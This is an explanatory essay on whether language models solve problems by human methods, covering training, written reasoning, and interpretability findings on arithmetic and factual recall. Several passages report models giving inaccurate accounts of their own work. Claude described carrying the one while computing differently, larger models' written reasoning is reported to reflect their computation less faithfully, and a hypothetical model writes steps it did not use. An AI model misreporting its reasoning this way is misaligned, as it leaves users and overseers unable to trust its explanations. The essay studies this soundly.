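# Do language models solve problems with human methods?

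## How a language model produces an answer, and what is in dispute

A large language model is a program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and they often answer mathematical problems with worked solutions like those in a textbook. Asked to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100, a model will typically reply that 1 and 100 make 101, that 2 and 99 also make 101, and that there are 50 such pairs, so the total is 50 × 101 = 5,050. This is correct, and schools teach the same method. But the written solution does not show whether the model reached 5,050 by pairing. The sum is famous, and its answer appears near the question in many texts, so the model could have recalled the number from memory and written the pairing steps to fit.

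People who build and study these systems disagree about such cases, including much harder ones. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. Sébastien Bubeck, who works at OpenAI, said of the proof in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) that the model was "reasoning like a human would". In the same article, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, hypothesizes that models instead perform "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. He thinks they stitch together a plausible solution from the many examples in their training text. Understanding this disagreement requires knowing what happens between the question and the answer.

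### From a text to the next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the one that comes next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The network gives each candidate a score: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

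p(word) = e^score(word) / (sum of e^score over all words)

The four probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. An answer of 200 tokens takes about 200 runs.

Because the draw is random, a model can answer the same question with the pairing solution one time and the formula n(n + 1)/2 another. Developers can make the draw more predictable by dividing the scores by a temperature below 1 before applying softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59. The printed solution is still one sample of those the model might have printed, which is one reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from it.

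A forward pass is one run of the network, from the input to the probabilities. Most current models are transformers, a type of network built as a stack of layers. Each layer takes the lists of numbers, called activations, that the layer below has computed for the tokens, combines information across tokens, and sends new lists to the layer above. The number of layers is usually fixed, which limits how many operations a single pass can perform in succession, however hard the question is. If a method is a sequence of intermediate results and operations that leads from a problem to its answer, then a model's method must be in the activations during a pass or in the tokens the model writes between passes.

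According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), models such as the company's own Claude learn strategies for solving problems during training, rather than getting them from programmers. The developers cannot simply read what those strategies are.

### What training rewards

Training begins with next-token prediction on an enormous body of text. Most of it comes from the web, and developers add more carefully chosen material. At each position, the model receives the text so far and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program then calculates a penalty, or loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. If that token is "all", to which the model gave 0.44, the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. For "that", the loss would be about 2.53. The program then adjusts the network's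 weights, the numbers that determine its computations, to reduce the average loss. Boris the Brave's *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (2026) puts the number of repetitions in the tens of trillions.

People wrote much of the text that language models are trained on, including worked solutions. A model that gives a high probability to "2" after "The square root of 4 is", one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, may have learned something about square roots or may have memorised a sentence. The loss depends on the probability, not on how the network arrived at it, and this is also true for a line of a proof. During this stage of training, the model always predicts from the actual preceding text, never from its own earlier guesses, so a worked solution gives it practice in predicting each step from the steps a person wrote before it. Other texts give totals without any working, so the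 network has to find its own way to predict the number. Anthropic suggests that this may be why learning to explain arithmetic can be separate from learning to do it.

Training a system to predict the next token does not necessarily limit it to shallow, last-minute guesses. As Boris the Brave points out, the computation that a model performs on one token also feeds its predictions for later tokens, and training adjusts that computation for all of them together. More generally, the task a system was trained on does not by itself determine how the system works internally, as the blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026).

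After this first stage, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, a small, old OpenAI model with no further training. It continued her words as if they came from a history book, inventing details about a president who resigned under fire. Developers therefore train the model further on instructions paired with suitable responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates a whole response, a person or program scores it, and the training program makes similar responses more or less likely depending on the score.

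Some of these scores reflect people's preferences, and they shape a model's manner and what it refuses to do. Others depend only on whether the answer is right. Mathematics is unusually well suited to scoring by correctness, because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language without human help. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, describes such checks as a practically unlimited source of feedback for training.

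The two kinds of training matter for the dispute because they have different effects. Training on prediction makes a model's written solutions more like those people write. Rewarding correct answers strengthens whatever process inside the network produced them, even an odd one. A proof checker is stricter because it checks every line, but it checks only the text, not the activations behind it.

People disagree about how much each stage contributes. Boris the Brave credits reinforcement learning with much of the behaviour that people call intelligent, and notes that it depends less on the quality of the training text and can take a model past human ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, holds that the other methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. They could both be partly right,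 if prediction supplies most of the material and rewards select and combine it. But Pachocki's view better supports the claim that models owe their techniques to people, because it traces most of what a model can do to its training text.

### Answering at once and answering after written reasoning

A less famous example is the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 38. Pairing them gives 19 pairs that each add up to 39, for a total of 741. If a user asks for the number alone, and 741 is a single token in the model's vocabulary, the model has to produce it in the forward pass that follows the question. Any intermediate results it uses, such as 19 and 39, exist only as activations and don't appear in the reply.

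When the model writes before it answers, it can state that there are 19 pairs and then that each pair adds up to 39. Every later pass takes the tokens "19" and "39" as input, so the model can use the text to store intermediate results. The limit on successive operations applies to each pass separately, so a calculation too long for one pass can be spread over many.

According to Quanta Magazine, users noticed in 2022 that models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems when asked to think step by step. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained models to write out such steps without being asked. This text is usually called "chain of thought". Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to the related names "reasoning traces" and "thinking traces" because these imply that the text resembles the steps a person might take and shows how the model works.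 "Written reasoning" is a more modest name because it describes what the tokens look like without implying what they do.

It is an open question what the written steps contribute to the answer. Later passes can use the tokens "19" and "39", but they may not, since the network may have computed 741 before it wrote anything about pairs. Written reasoning also doesn't show the whole method. When the model writes that 19 × 39 = 741, it produces the product in one or a few forward passes, and the same question arises about how it did that smaller calculation. A person's working has similar gaps, since nobody writes down how they know that 9 × 9 is 81.

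An outsider who wants to compare a model's written steps with its computation may have only a paraphrase of those steps. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw written reasoning of their reasoning models. For the unit distance proof, OpenAI released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model.

### Displayed, carried out, inherited

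The question of whether a model solved a problem "with a human method" combines three claims, and much of the misunderstanding in the debate comes from treating them as one.

One claim is that the technique is displayed, meaning that the model's text sets out a technique that people use. Anyone who knows the technique can check this by reading the text. A second claim is that the technique is carried out, meaning that the computation that produced the answer went through the technique's intermediate results and operations. Reading the text cannot establish this, and testing it requires first deciding how closely a computation must match a technique to count as the same one. A third claim is that the technique is inherited, meaning that it came from people through the model's training text and that those people deserve credit for it. This claim is partly historical and partly ethical, and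 someone can accept the history while disputing what credit is due.

Any one of the three can hold while the other two fail, and sums like the ones above are enough to show it.

Suppose a model is asked for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and answers only "5,050", because that number so often followed the question in its training text. The model neither shows a technique in its answer nor uses one to produce it. But the answer is in the training text because people worked it out by pairing the numbers, so the model is repeating a result of their technique.

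Suppose next that a model has trained on many bare totals but no description of pairing, and that its network has learned to pair numbers. When a user asks for the sum from 1 to 38, the network forms 19 pairs that each add up to 39, but the model prints only "741", without showing the pairing. People supplied the totals it trained on, but not the technique.

A case where the model only displays the technique is harder to construct. If the training text again never mentions pairing, and the developers reward solutions that readers find easy to follow, the model might learn by trial and error to write solutions with pairs while computing the answer from a running total inside the network. No person would have supplied the idea of pairing, and the model would not have used it to compute the answer.

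Real cases are usually mixed. A model that prints the pairing solution to the famous sum almost certainly inherited the technique, but it is unclear whether the model carried it out. With a new proof, the uncertainty may instead be about where the method came from. According to Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), some recent AI results in mathematics are counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove, and others are new applications of known techniques. A known technique applied to a new problem was plausibly inherited. Counterexamples have to be traced case by case, since a model might find one with inherited techniques or by a search that nobody had tried.

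### Why it matters which claim is true

The most practical reason to care which method a model uses is that different methods lead to different errors. Someone who adds the numbers from 1 to 37 by pairing gets 18 pairs of 38, with 19 left over in the middle, for a total of 703. A careless pupil who forgets the 19 will write 684. If a model carries out pairing, one might expect it to make the same mistake. If it recalls sums it has seen, it will make mistakes on rare sums, whether the count of numbers is odd or even, and these may come without warning after many correct answers to common sums. A user who has read only the method displayed in the answer will then look for mistakes in the wrong place.

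The same question affects whether users can trust a model's explanations. A printed solution can serve as an argument, which readers can judge by its steps, whatever happened inside the network. It can also serve as a report of why the model gave its answer, but then it is useful only if the computation did what the text describes. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that people want "the right answer for the right reason" so that they can trust these systems, including in fields where answers can't be verified. Bubeck thinks it more productive to talk about what the models can do. That is reasonable for a proof that a computer has checked, since the theorem is true however the model found it. It helps much less when nobody can check the answer, because the stated reasons may be the user's only basis for judging it.

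Who deserves credit for a model's answer depends on where its ideas came from, and hardly at all on what the network computed. Alper and colleagues complain that models trained on published mathematics often return results without properly citing the human work they combine, and they ask mathematicians to actively find and name the sources. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow agrees that models draw on human work that deserves acknowledgment, but in Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) he says he would not list the mathematicians whose work went into the training data behind the unit distance proof as authors, even if one could. Mathematicians cite the work they rely on, he writes, and the OpenAI paper has a healthy list of references. This treats the model like a student who learns induction from a teacher and does not put the teacher's name on every later proof.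 The comparison works best when the sources of an idea are known. A model may reproduce an idea from a little-read paper with no sign of where it came from, and then nobody can cite the paper until someone recognises the idea.

Ideas may also reach a company other than through published text. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can develop a singularity in finite time. The announcement raised questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the issue at stake is whether researchers can safely use the leading companies' tools on unpublished work.

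## The main positions and the case for each

People who debate whether language models solve problems with human methods mostly hold one of four positions. Some think models use methods much like people's. Others think models reach the same answers by methods of their own. A third group cares less about what the network computes than about where its techniques came from, and holds that models recombine what people have written. A fourth says the question has no single answer until someone chooses a level of description at which to compare the two methods.

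Some of these positions are compatible. If a model carries out a technique it learned from people, the recombination view and the view that models work like people are both true of it.

### Models use methods like people's

In his Astral Codex Ten essay on next-token prediction, Scott Alexander argues in detail against the view that a model is "just" a next-token predictor and so cannot be thinking about a problem as a person does.

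Alexander's argument starts with how people learn to add. Evolution selected human genomes for survival and reproduction, but a genome is too small to store everything a person needs to know, such as the vocabulary of a native language, so it builds a brain that learns. According to predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience, the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input and adjusting its connections to predict better. In an example Alexander admits is oversimplified, a child learns addition partly because only addition correctly predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is".

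Alexander draws a parallel between language models and humans. AI companies correspond to evolution, since they could not write down everything a model should know and gave it a learning algorithm instead. Next-token prediction corresponds to predictive coding. He points out that people do sums by steps such as carrying the one. They don't think about how to have children, even though evolution selected for reproduction, and they don't experience the sum as a prediction of sense data. So the way developers train a model does not imply that it answers "three plus three" by consulting statistics about which tokens tend to appear near "three".

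Alexander cites Anthropic's work on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break as an example of what training does leave behind. The model must track how many characters the line already holds. Giving each possible count its own dimension would use too many dimensions, and the network could not read a single steadily growing number precisely enough. The trained model instead uses six dimensions, in which the counts lie along a helix, and compares counts by rotating such curves. Alexander doubts that this is any stranger than the brain, where one team describes the cells that track location in terms of high-dimensional doughnut-shaped surfaces. He concludes that models, like people, have ordinary thoughts on top of bizarre machinery.

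This argument is a good answer to the objection that a simple training task rules out real calculation, since the same objection would apply to people. But the argument does not show that models and people use the same methods, because similar pressures can produce different solutions. For example, octopuses and people both evolved eyes with a lens and a retina, but the octopus retina faces the opposite way.

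A method like "carrying the one" belongs to a level between the training process and the helices. Alexander presents no evidence from inside a model for that level. His example is also awkward, because Claude's explanation of how it adds 36 and 59 is that it carries the one, but Anthropic found that it does something else. Alexander allows for "some algorithmic differences" between people and models and thinks some might be important, so his essay is compatible with models adding in a quite different way from people.

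Anthropic found more direct evidence of human-like methods in another task. Its researchers look for features, which are patterns of activations that represent something recognisable. When they asked Claude for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, they saw features for Dallas being in Texas connect to a separate feature for Austin being the capital of Texas. They then tested this with an intervention, which means changing activations during a run to see whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". A person who did not know the answer by heart would also identify the state first.

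Some researchers expect that language models and people will often converge on similar mechanisms. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) defends this expectation in a reply to critics of the idea that language models can inform the study of human language. One of the critics, Resnik, asks readers to imagine aliens who learned to produce language by reading everything people had ever written, and sees no reason why the aliens' brains should correspond to ours. The evidence that models converge even with each other is mixed, and such convergence would not by itself show that they converge with people. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothesis that models come to share one representation of the world as they become more capable. A later analysis corrected for model size and found much weaker evidence of overall agreement, though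 models still tended to represent the same items as close to each other.

If models do use methods like people's, researchers who look inside them should keep finding intermediate results that a person would recognise, and changing one of those results should change the answer accordingly. Problems that are hard for people should also tend to be hard for models. If models solved many tasks correctly without the expected intermediate results, that would be strong evidence against the position. Alexander could reply that those cases only concern low-level machinery, but if every mismatch counts as machinery, the position is no longer a claim about methods.

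### Models reach the same answers by different methods

Several researchers who study the computations inside networks have drawn this conclusion from how models do arithmetic. In Anthropic's account, Claude adds two-digit numbers by estimating the total and separately working out the last digit, a strategy it developed on its own in training. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) cites other work in which models do arithmetic with many heuristics, partial rules that each narrow down the answer, rather than with one coherent algorithm.

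A plausible reason is that school addition suits someone with a pencil, who can take as many steps as the sum needs but can attend to only one or two digits at a time. A forward pass allows a limited number of successive steps but a huge number of operations at each, so a network that has to give the total at once would gain little from passing a carry from column to column.

Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, recounts a case that researchers were able to work out. They trained a small network on modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of clock faces, in which 9 + 5 makes 2 on a twelve-hour clock. The network could have memorised its answers. Instead it converted addition into rotation about a circle, using trigonometric identities of the kind

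cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

Nobody had taught the network this method, and its designers did not expect it. Park stresses that they could decode it only because they recognised the mathematics as Fourier analysis. The method was unlike the way people add, but a mathematician could still follow it.

Pierucci and colleagues ask whether models use "xeno-representations", their term for distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Part of their case is mathematical. Any description a person could write is a finite string of symbols, and one could in principle put all such strings in a single endless list. An idealised network has infinitely many possible states, and each set of those states defines a property. There are too many such sets to fit in even an endless list, so some possible properties have no description.

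They accept that this supports their position only weakly. Whether trained models use any of the indescribable properties is an empirical question, and most of those properties are arbitrary collections of states that would be useless for predicting text. A real network also stores its numbers to limited precision, so it has only finitely many states.

Their point about research tools is a stronger objection to the view that models think as people do. Many of the tools start from a human label. For example, a probe is a simple classifier trained to read a quantity that a researcher has chosen from a model's activations. Such a search finds human concepts if they are there but little else, so a long list of human concepts found in models is weaker evidence that they think like people than it seems. Pierucci and colleagues propose that researchers also locate representations, alter them and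 measure the effects before knowing what, if anything, those representations mean in human terms.

Timothy Gowers argues, without looking inside the models, that they do research differently from people. He won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and was among the nine mathematicians who checked the unit distance disproof. He wrote *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. He starts from the fact that models clearly know a great deal of mathematics and are fast enough to make many failed attempts. He guesses that they therefore tend to try a lot of ideas, few of them very new, until one works. For the moment, people are better at digging deeper into a problem until the solution appears.

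Gowers suggests that people have a "nose" for whether an approach is getting anywhere, which models so far lack. It lets a mathematician abandon most branches of a search early. When he discussed open problems with ChatGPT, it would often end by saying it had reduced his question to a narrower one, which sounded promising until it had happened five times without obvious progress. He sees two reasons why training might not correct this. Published proofs are tidied up and don't show how mathematicians found them, so there are few examples to learn from. And when searching is easy for a system, it has little incentive to be selective.

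Gowers presents the idea as a guess, based on experts' reactions and his own conversations. Models also practise through reinforcement learning, so they do not depend entirely on tidy proofs. Gowers suggests a reward that penalises dead ends, and he thinks it likely that models will acquire the missing judgment quite soon.

The different-methods view predicts that models will reach correct answers through unfamiliar intermediate results and make mistakes where a pupil would not. It would be hard to defend if better research tools showed that these oddities were familiar techniques nobody had recognised. It also needs a fair account of how people solve problems. Someone who adds 36 and 59 by taking 1 from 36 + 60 has not carried anything, so a model that doesn't use the school technique may still be using a human one.

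### Models recombine what people wrote

In 2021, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a critique of the drive to build ever larger language models. They compared the models to stochastic (involving chance) parrots because, they argued, a model strings words together according to how such words tend to occur, without reference to what they mean, and readers supply the meaning. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) explains how this might account for hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. It also argues that the metaphor no longer fits models that reason in writing before they answer.

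The parrot argument does not settle which method a model uses, because a system can carry out a method without understanding it, as a pocket calculator does with addition. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) classes "stochastic parrots" as a misconception that grows out of a truth about training, and separately discusses the belief that models only memorise. It warns that someone who takes all of a model's output for copied text will miss both genuine recombination and the cases where copying is a real risk.

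The phrase "stochastic parrots" has since become a joke. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Aaronson (2026) used the title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* and had to add a note for readers who took it seriously.

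The recombination view is a stronger position than parroting because it allows that the result can be new and correct. In *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, Gangloff (2026) holds that current systems search over a learned stock of existing moves. These include named lemmas and constructions, as well as fragments of informal reasoning that a reader might not notice as separate steps. Such a system can find a new instance of a kind of object that someone has already specified, but he argues that it cannot invent a new kind of object. He tests this claim against four ways mathematicians have produced new concepts.

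Reflexive mathematics makes an existing practice an object of study. In 1936, Alan Turing turned the work of a clerk who calculates by following a rulebook into a formal object, now called the Turing machine. AI systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve propose candidates and score them, but the problem statement specifies what kind of candidate to look for. Turing had no list of possible formalisations of computing to score, and he first had to see that calculating could be formalised.

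In analogical mathematics, the new concept comes from the sciences. Andrey Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai redefined entropy, a quantity from physics, so that mathematicians could distinguish abstract systems they had been unable to tell apart. Gangloff is most hopeful about this kind of mathematics. He thinks an AI able to experiment on a simulated physical world might notice quantities worth borrowing.

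Problem-driven mathematics produces concepts as a by-product of solving a particular problem. Gangloff finds that current systems are good at finding a witness, meaning a construction or counterexample that settles the problem, but have not produced anything like group theory. By 1824, Niels Henrik Abel had shown that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. No collection of examples could explain why some of these equations can still be solved that way. Évariste Galois explained it by associating each equation with a group of rearrangements of its solutions.

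The last of the four is bridging distant fields. In work published in 2021, a machine-learning model found a correlation between two kinds of quantities that mathematicians already knew how to compute for knots, and a mathematician then constructed a theorem to explain it. Gangloff expects AI to keep finding such connections when the things to be connected are already available to compare, but not to build the connecting theory where none exists.

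He means that current systems cannot reach these things however long they search. He acknowledges that the weak point is his claim that the systems are recombination engines, which he calls "a conjecture inferred from an observed pattern". The pattern is that nearly every headline result from self-directed AI discovery is a witness. He also cites the arithmetic heuristics as indirect support.

Neither piece of evidence is very strong. The heuristics suggest that a network can work without a general procedure, but the network seems to have found many of them itself, which hardly shows that it recombines human moves. As for the pattern, the Riemann hypothesis is a statement about infinitely many numbers, and a single witness cannot prove it. Gangloff could answer that people posed that problem and that Alpöge guided the work. But people also posed the problems for FunSearch and AlphaEvolve,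 and he uses their results as examples of the pattern. Gowers had already cast doubt on the division in August. Most proofs include a search for a witness. For example, to prove that no continuous deformation turns a doughnut's surface into a sphere, which is a claim about all deformations, mathematicians look for one property that distinguishes the two.

This does not refute the recombination thesis, since a proof of a general statement can still consist of known techniques. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, offers the thesis some indirect support. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing", but says that as far as he has heard it has introduced no new techniques or concepts. He emphasises the human contributions of Alpöge's guidance over months and a library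 of more than two million lines of mathematics written for Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. The result reminds him of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov he describes as "an absolutely amazing use of brute force".

That view concerns search and outside help more than recombination, and Marcus does not endorse Gangloff's thesis. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the system behind an earlier release of OpenAI results might be a real step towards general intelligence or only a clever use of Lean and artificial training data, and that OpenAI had disclosed too little to tell. He also calls the Riemann proof inelegant because of its reported 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later admitted this figure was a joke,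 put the length at about 60,000 pages and guessed that most of it was unnecessary. The length is therefore poor evidence of how much brute force the proof required.

Gangloff says a system would refute his view if it proposed a new category of object that later proved useful. He expects a real new concept to be short and widely reused, whereas a counterexample is typically long and specific to its problem. The test is fair but slow, because mathematicians may need years to see what a concept is good for. It also leaves room for argument about what counts as recombination, since he concedes that every new definition, which would include those of Galois, is in some way made of old parts.

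### The answer depends on the level of description

Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, give a reason to distrust a simple yes or no. A model can match people in its outputs without matching the way they attempt, fail and revise, and it can match that process without sharing the brain's algorithm. One model working on one problem can therefore be humanlike in some of these respects and not in others. They think current models do well on outputs, carry out some parts of the process and only display others, and are unlikely to use the brain's algorithm, which they say models don't need.

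*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) makes the related point that rules and symbols can correctly describe the problem a human mind is solving, even if the processes that solve it use no symbols. Likewise, a researcher who says that a model is counting characters need not disagree with one who says that it is rotating helices.

If this position is right, many disputes should shrink once both sides say which level they mean. Bubeck, who thinks that OpenAI's model reasoned like a human, and Kambhampati, who calls what models do approximate retrieval, might agree about every activation in a network and still disagree about what counts as "reasoning". The position would seem much less useful if people who agreed on a level and had all the evidence they wanted still disagreed. The levels may also be hard to separate. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025)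 notes that neural networks blur the line between an algorithm and its implementation, so choosing a level may not give a clear standard.

The position that the answer depends on the level can also be used to avoid answering. Someone who accepts it still has to pick a level. For a user who wants to know where a model will go wrong, the intermediate results and operations matter most.

### Where the positions part

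Six disagreements separate these positions, and different evidence bears on each.

The first question to settle is what makes two methods the same, because the answer determines what counts as evidence. If sharing the main intermediate results is enough, the Texas step clearly supports the view that models work like people. If the methods must also share the operations that lead from one result to the next, the Texas step is only partial support, since nobody has shown that a person gets from Dallas to Texas the way Claude does.

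People also disagree about what happens inside a forward pass. Both sides can cite Anthropic's research on a single model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first identified Texas, as a person would, but it added 36 and 59 using an unfamiliar strategy. The answer may depend on the task. Training text often states that Dallas is in Texas, but it probably gives many sums without showing the working.

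Another kind of evidence is behaviour, such as which problems models get wrong and how they respond when someone alters a problem. It is easy to read too much into a match with human behaviour. Richardson and colleagues discuss Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices on new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. Yet it often still predicts them when researchers remove the task instructions or make them misleading, so it seems not to be using what the instructions mean. *LLMorphism* (2026) warns that people may also make the reverse mistake, noticing that model text resembles human text and concluding that human thought works like a language model.

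Whether a model's answer depends on its written steps matters most to those who think that models use human methods. If later passes through the model depend on those steps, a model that writes out a human technique is also carrying it out, even if each pass computes its part in an odd way. Richardson and colleagues doubt that readers can assume this dependence. They describe written reasoning as at best a partial and unreliable record of the process behind an answer, and report that larger models' written reasoning can reflect their computation less faithfully than smaller models' does.

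Self-reports raise a similar problem. Claude's false account of carrying the one is the standard warning, but it does not show that models differ from people. Gangloff cites a 1977 study by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people confidently gave the wrong causes for their own behaviour. Alexander makes the related point that nobody could have discovered the helices by asking Claude. If self-reports are poor evidence for both models and people, a false one does not show whether their underlying methods match.

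The last disagreement is over whether new results need new methods. In *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026), Bubeck recalls that a year earlier people thought models might never go beyond their training data. Models have since proved new theorems, which settles the question for results but not for methods. Gowers reports that experts who were amazed by a model's solution often decided, on a closer look, that the approach was not especially novel. Physics World describes one exception, in which a model solved a problem of Paul Erdős's in less than a page after mathematicians had spent 60 years on it. Erdős had framed the problem in terms of probability, and the model started from somewhere else.

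Since an idea that looks original may still come from the training text, Gowers suggests giving carefully chosen problems to weaker models that developers have partly shielded from the mathematical literature. He also says he would be convinced by a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which asks how many points one can choose from a certain high-dimensional grid without any three lying on a line. That proof greatly improved on the earlier bounds with a technique unlike anything he had thought of trying, and other mathematicians rushed to find other uses for it.

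## What would make a model's method the same as a person's

Saying that a model solves a problem the way a person does requires a standard for when two methods are the same. Researchers often start from a scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr published in 1982. He held that one can describe any information-processing system at three levels: what it computes, what steps it follows, and what it is physically made of.

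The computational level covers what the system computes. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* recounts Marr's example of a cash register. Shoppers expect the same total whatever order the cashier rings up the items in. Expectations like this correspond to the rules of arithmetic, so a shopper can tell without opening the register that it adds. The algorithmic level covers the steps by which the register adds and the way it represents the numbers. The implementation level covers a system's physical parts, which might be gears, chips or neurons.

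To say that a model and a person use the same method is a claim about the algorithmic level. Nobody disputes that a model and a person who both add correctly match at the computational level, or that a network running on chips differs from a brain at the implementation level. The same paper illustrates the distinction with flight, where all birds obey the same aerodynamics but some species flap and others soar.

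The sum 98 + 47 shows how two methods can differ at this level. Someone who learned column addition at school adds the units, carries, and then adds the tens:

8 + 7 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1

9 + 4 + 1 = 14, so the answer is 145

Someone who notices that 98 is almost 100 may move 2 from one number to the other, which psychologists call compensation:

98 + 2 = 100 and 47 − 2 = 45

100 + 45 = 145

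The two methods give the same answer but share no intermediate results. Column addition produces 15, a carried 1 and 14, while compensation produces 100 and 45. They also lead to different mistakes. A pupil who forgets the carry gets 13 tens and writes 135. Someone who compensates in the wrong direction adds 2 to 47 instead of subtracting it, and gets 100 + 49 = 149.

### How finely to describe a method

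The description of column addition above leaves out how the pupil knows that 8 + 7 is 15. She might remember it, count up from 8, or move 2 from the 7 to the 8 to make 10 and then add the remaining 5. Two pupils who write identical columns can therefore have the same method under that description but different methods under one that includes how they add the digits.

This is true of computations in general. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example from machine learning. Stochastic gradient descent is a broad method for training a network, Adam is a more specific version of it, and a program that runs Adam must also specify details such as the step size. A description can also be coarser than the one above. Column addition and compensation both break numbers up and regroup them around multiples of ten, so someone might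 count them as one method and contrast it with recalling the answer.

The coarsest and finest descriptions of a method don't help here. The coarsest description of the sum is that 98 and 47 go in and 145 comes out, which is just the computational level again. At the finest, a network's circuit is a perfectly accurate description of itself, but *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this description is not very useful. In that much detail, no model shares a method with any person, and probably no two people share one.

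How finely we should describe a method depends on what we want to predict. To predict when someone's sums will be too small by ten, we need to know only that they carry, not how they add the digits in a column to get 15.

### People do not have one method

For about 15 years, psychologists thought that children in the first two years of school add small numbers by starting from the larger number and counting up by the smaller, so that 3 + 6 becomes "6, 7, 8, 9". If so, children should take steadily longer as the smaller number grows, and measurements in both Europe and North America showed this pattern.

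Siegler (1988), in *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, explains why this was wrong. Besides timing children, he asked them how they had solved each problem. They described five approaches, and most children used at least three. The averaged times had fitted a single method, counting up from the larger number, but children reported using it on only 36% of trials. The times supported their reports. On trials where children reported using that method, the old model accounted for 86% of the variation in times, but on the other trials it never accounted for as much as 40%.

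People use a similar variety of methods for larger sums. Lemaire and Brun, in *Age-Related Changes in Children’s Strategies for Solving Two-Digit Addition Problems*, found that third and fifth graders used nine strategies, and that individual fifth graders used more of them than individual third graders did. Adults' methods are at least as varied. Ashkenazi and Najjar (2018), in *Non-adaptive strategy selection in adults with high mathematical anxiety*, sorted college students' approaches to two-digit sums into 13 categories. The students worked column by column on 56% of trials. They rounded the first number up, such as from 98 to 100 in 98 + 47, on about 1% of problems without a carry and 9% of problems with one.

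Even one person may use different methods for the same sum. *Cognitive Development Is a Reconstruction Process that May Follow Different Pathways* describes another of Siegler's studies, in which five-year-olds used eight strategies between them, and a child sometimes switched strategies when the same problem came up again.

The list of human strategies is long enough that it is fairly easy to find one a model resembles a bit. A more demanding comparison would also check whether the model chooses between strategies as people do, for instance by compensating when a number is close to 100 and working by columns when it isn't.

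Siegler's result suggests a similar risk in research on networks. A model may also mix methods, so a researcher who averages over thousands of sums could describe a procedure that the model uses on only some of them.

### Same answers and same errors

Evidence that a model and a person share a method comes in four grades: they give the same answers, they make the same errors, the network contains the same intermediate results, and the network uses those results.

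Matching answers are the weakest evidence that a model uses a person's method. A model that gets a thousand sums right has some way of adding those numbers, but it may not be the way a person does it. Wrong answers are not decisive either, since people who know column addition well still make slips. A consistent limit is stronger evidence. Column addition works for numbers of any length, so a model that is reliable with three digits but usually fails with ten is at least not carrying out the general procedure reliably.

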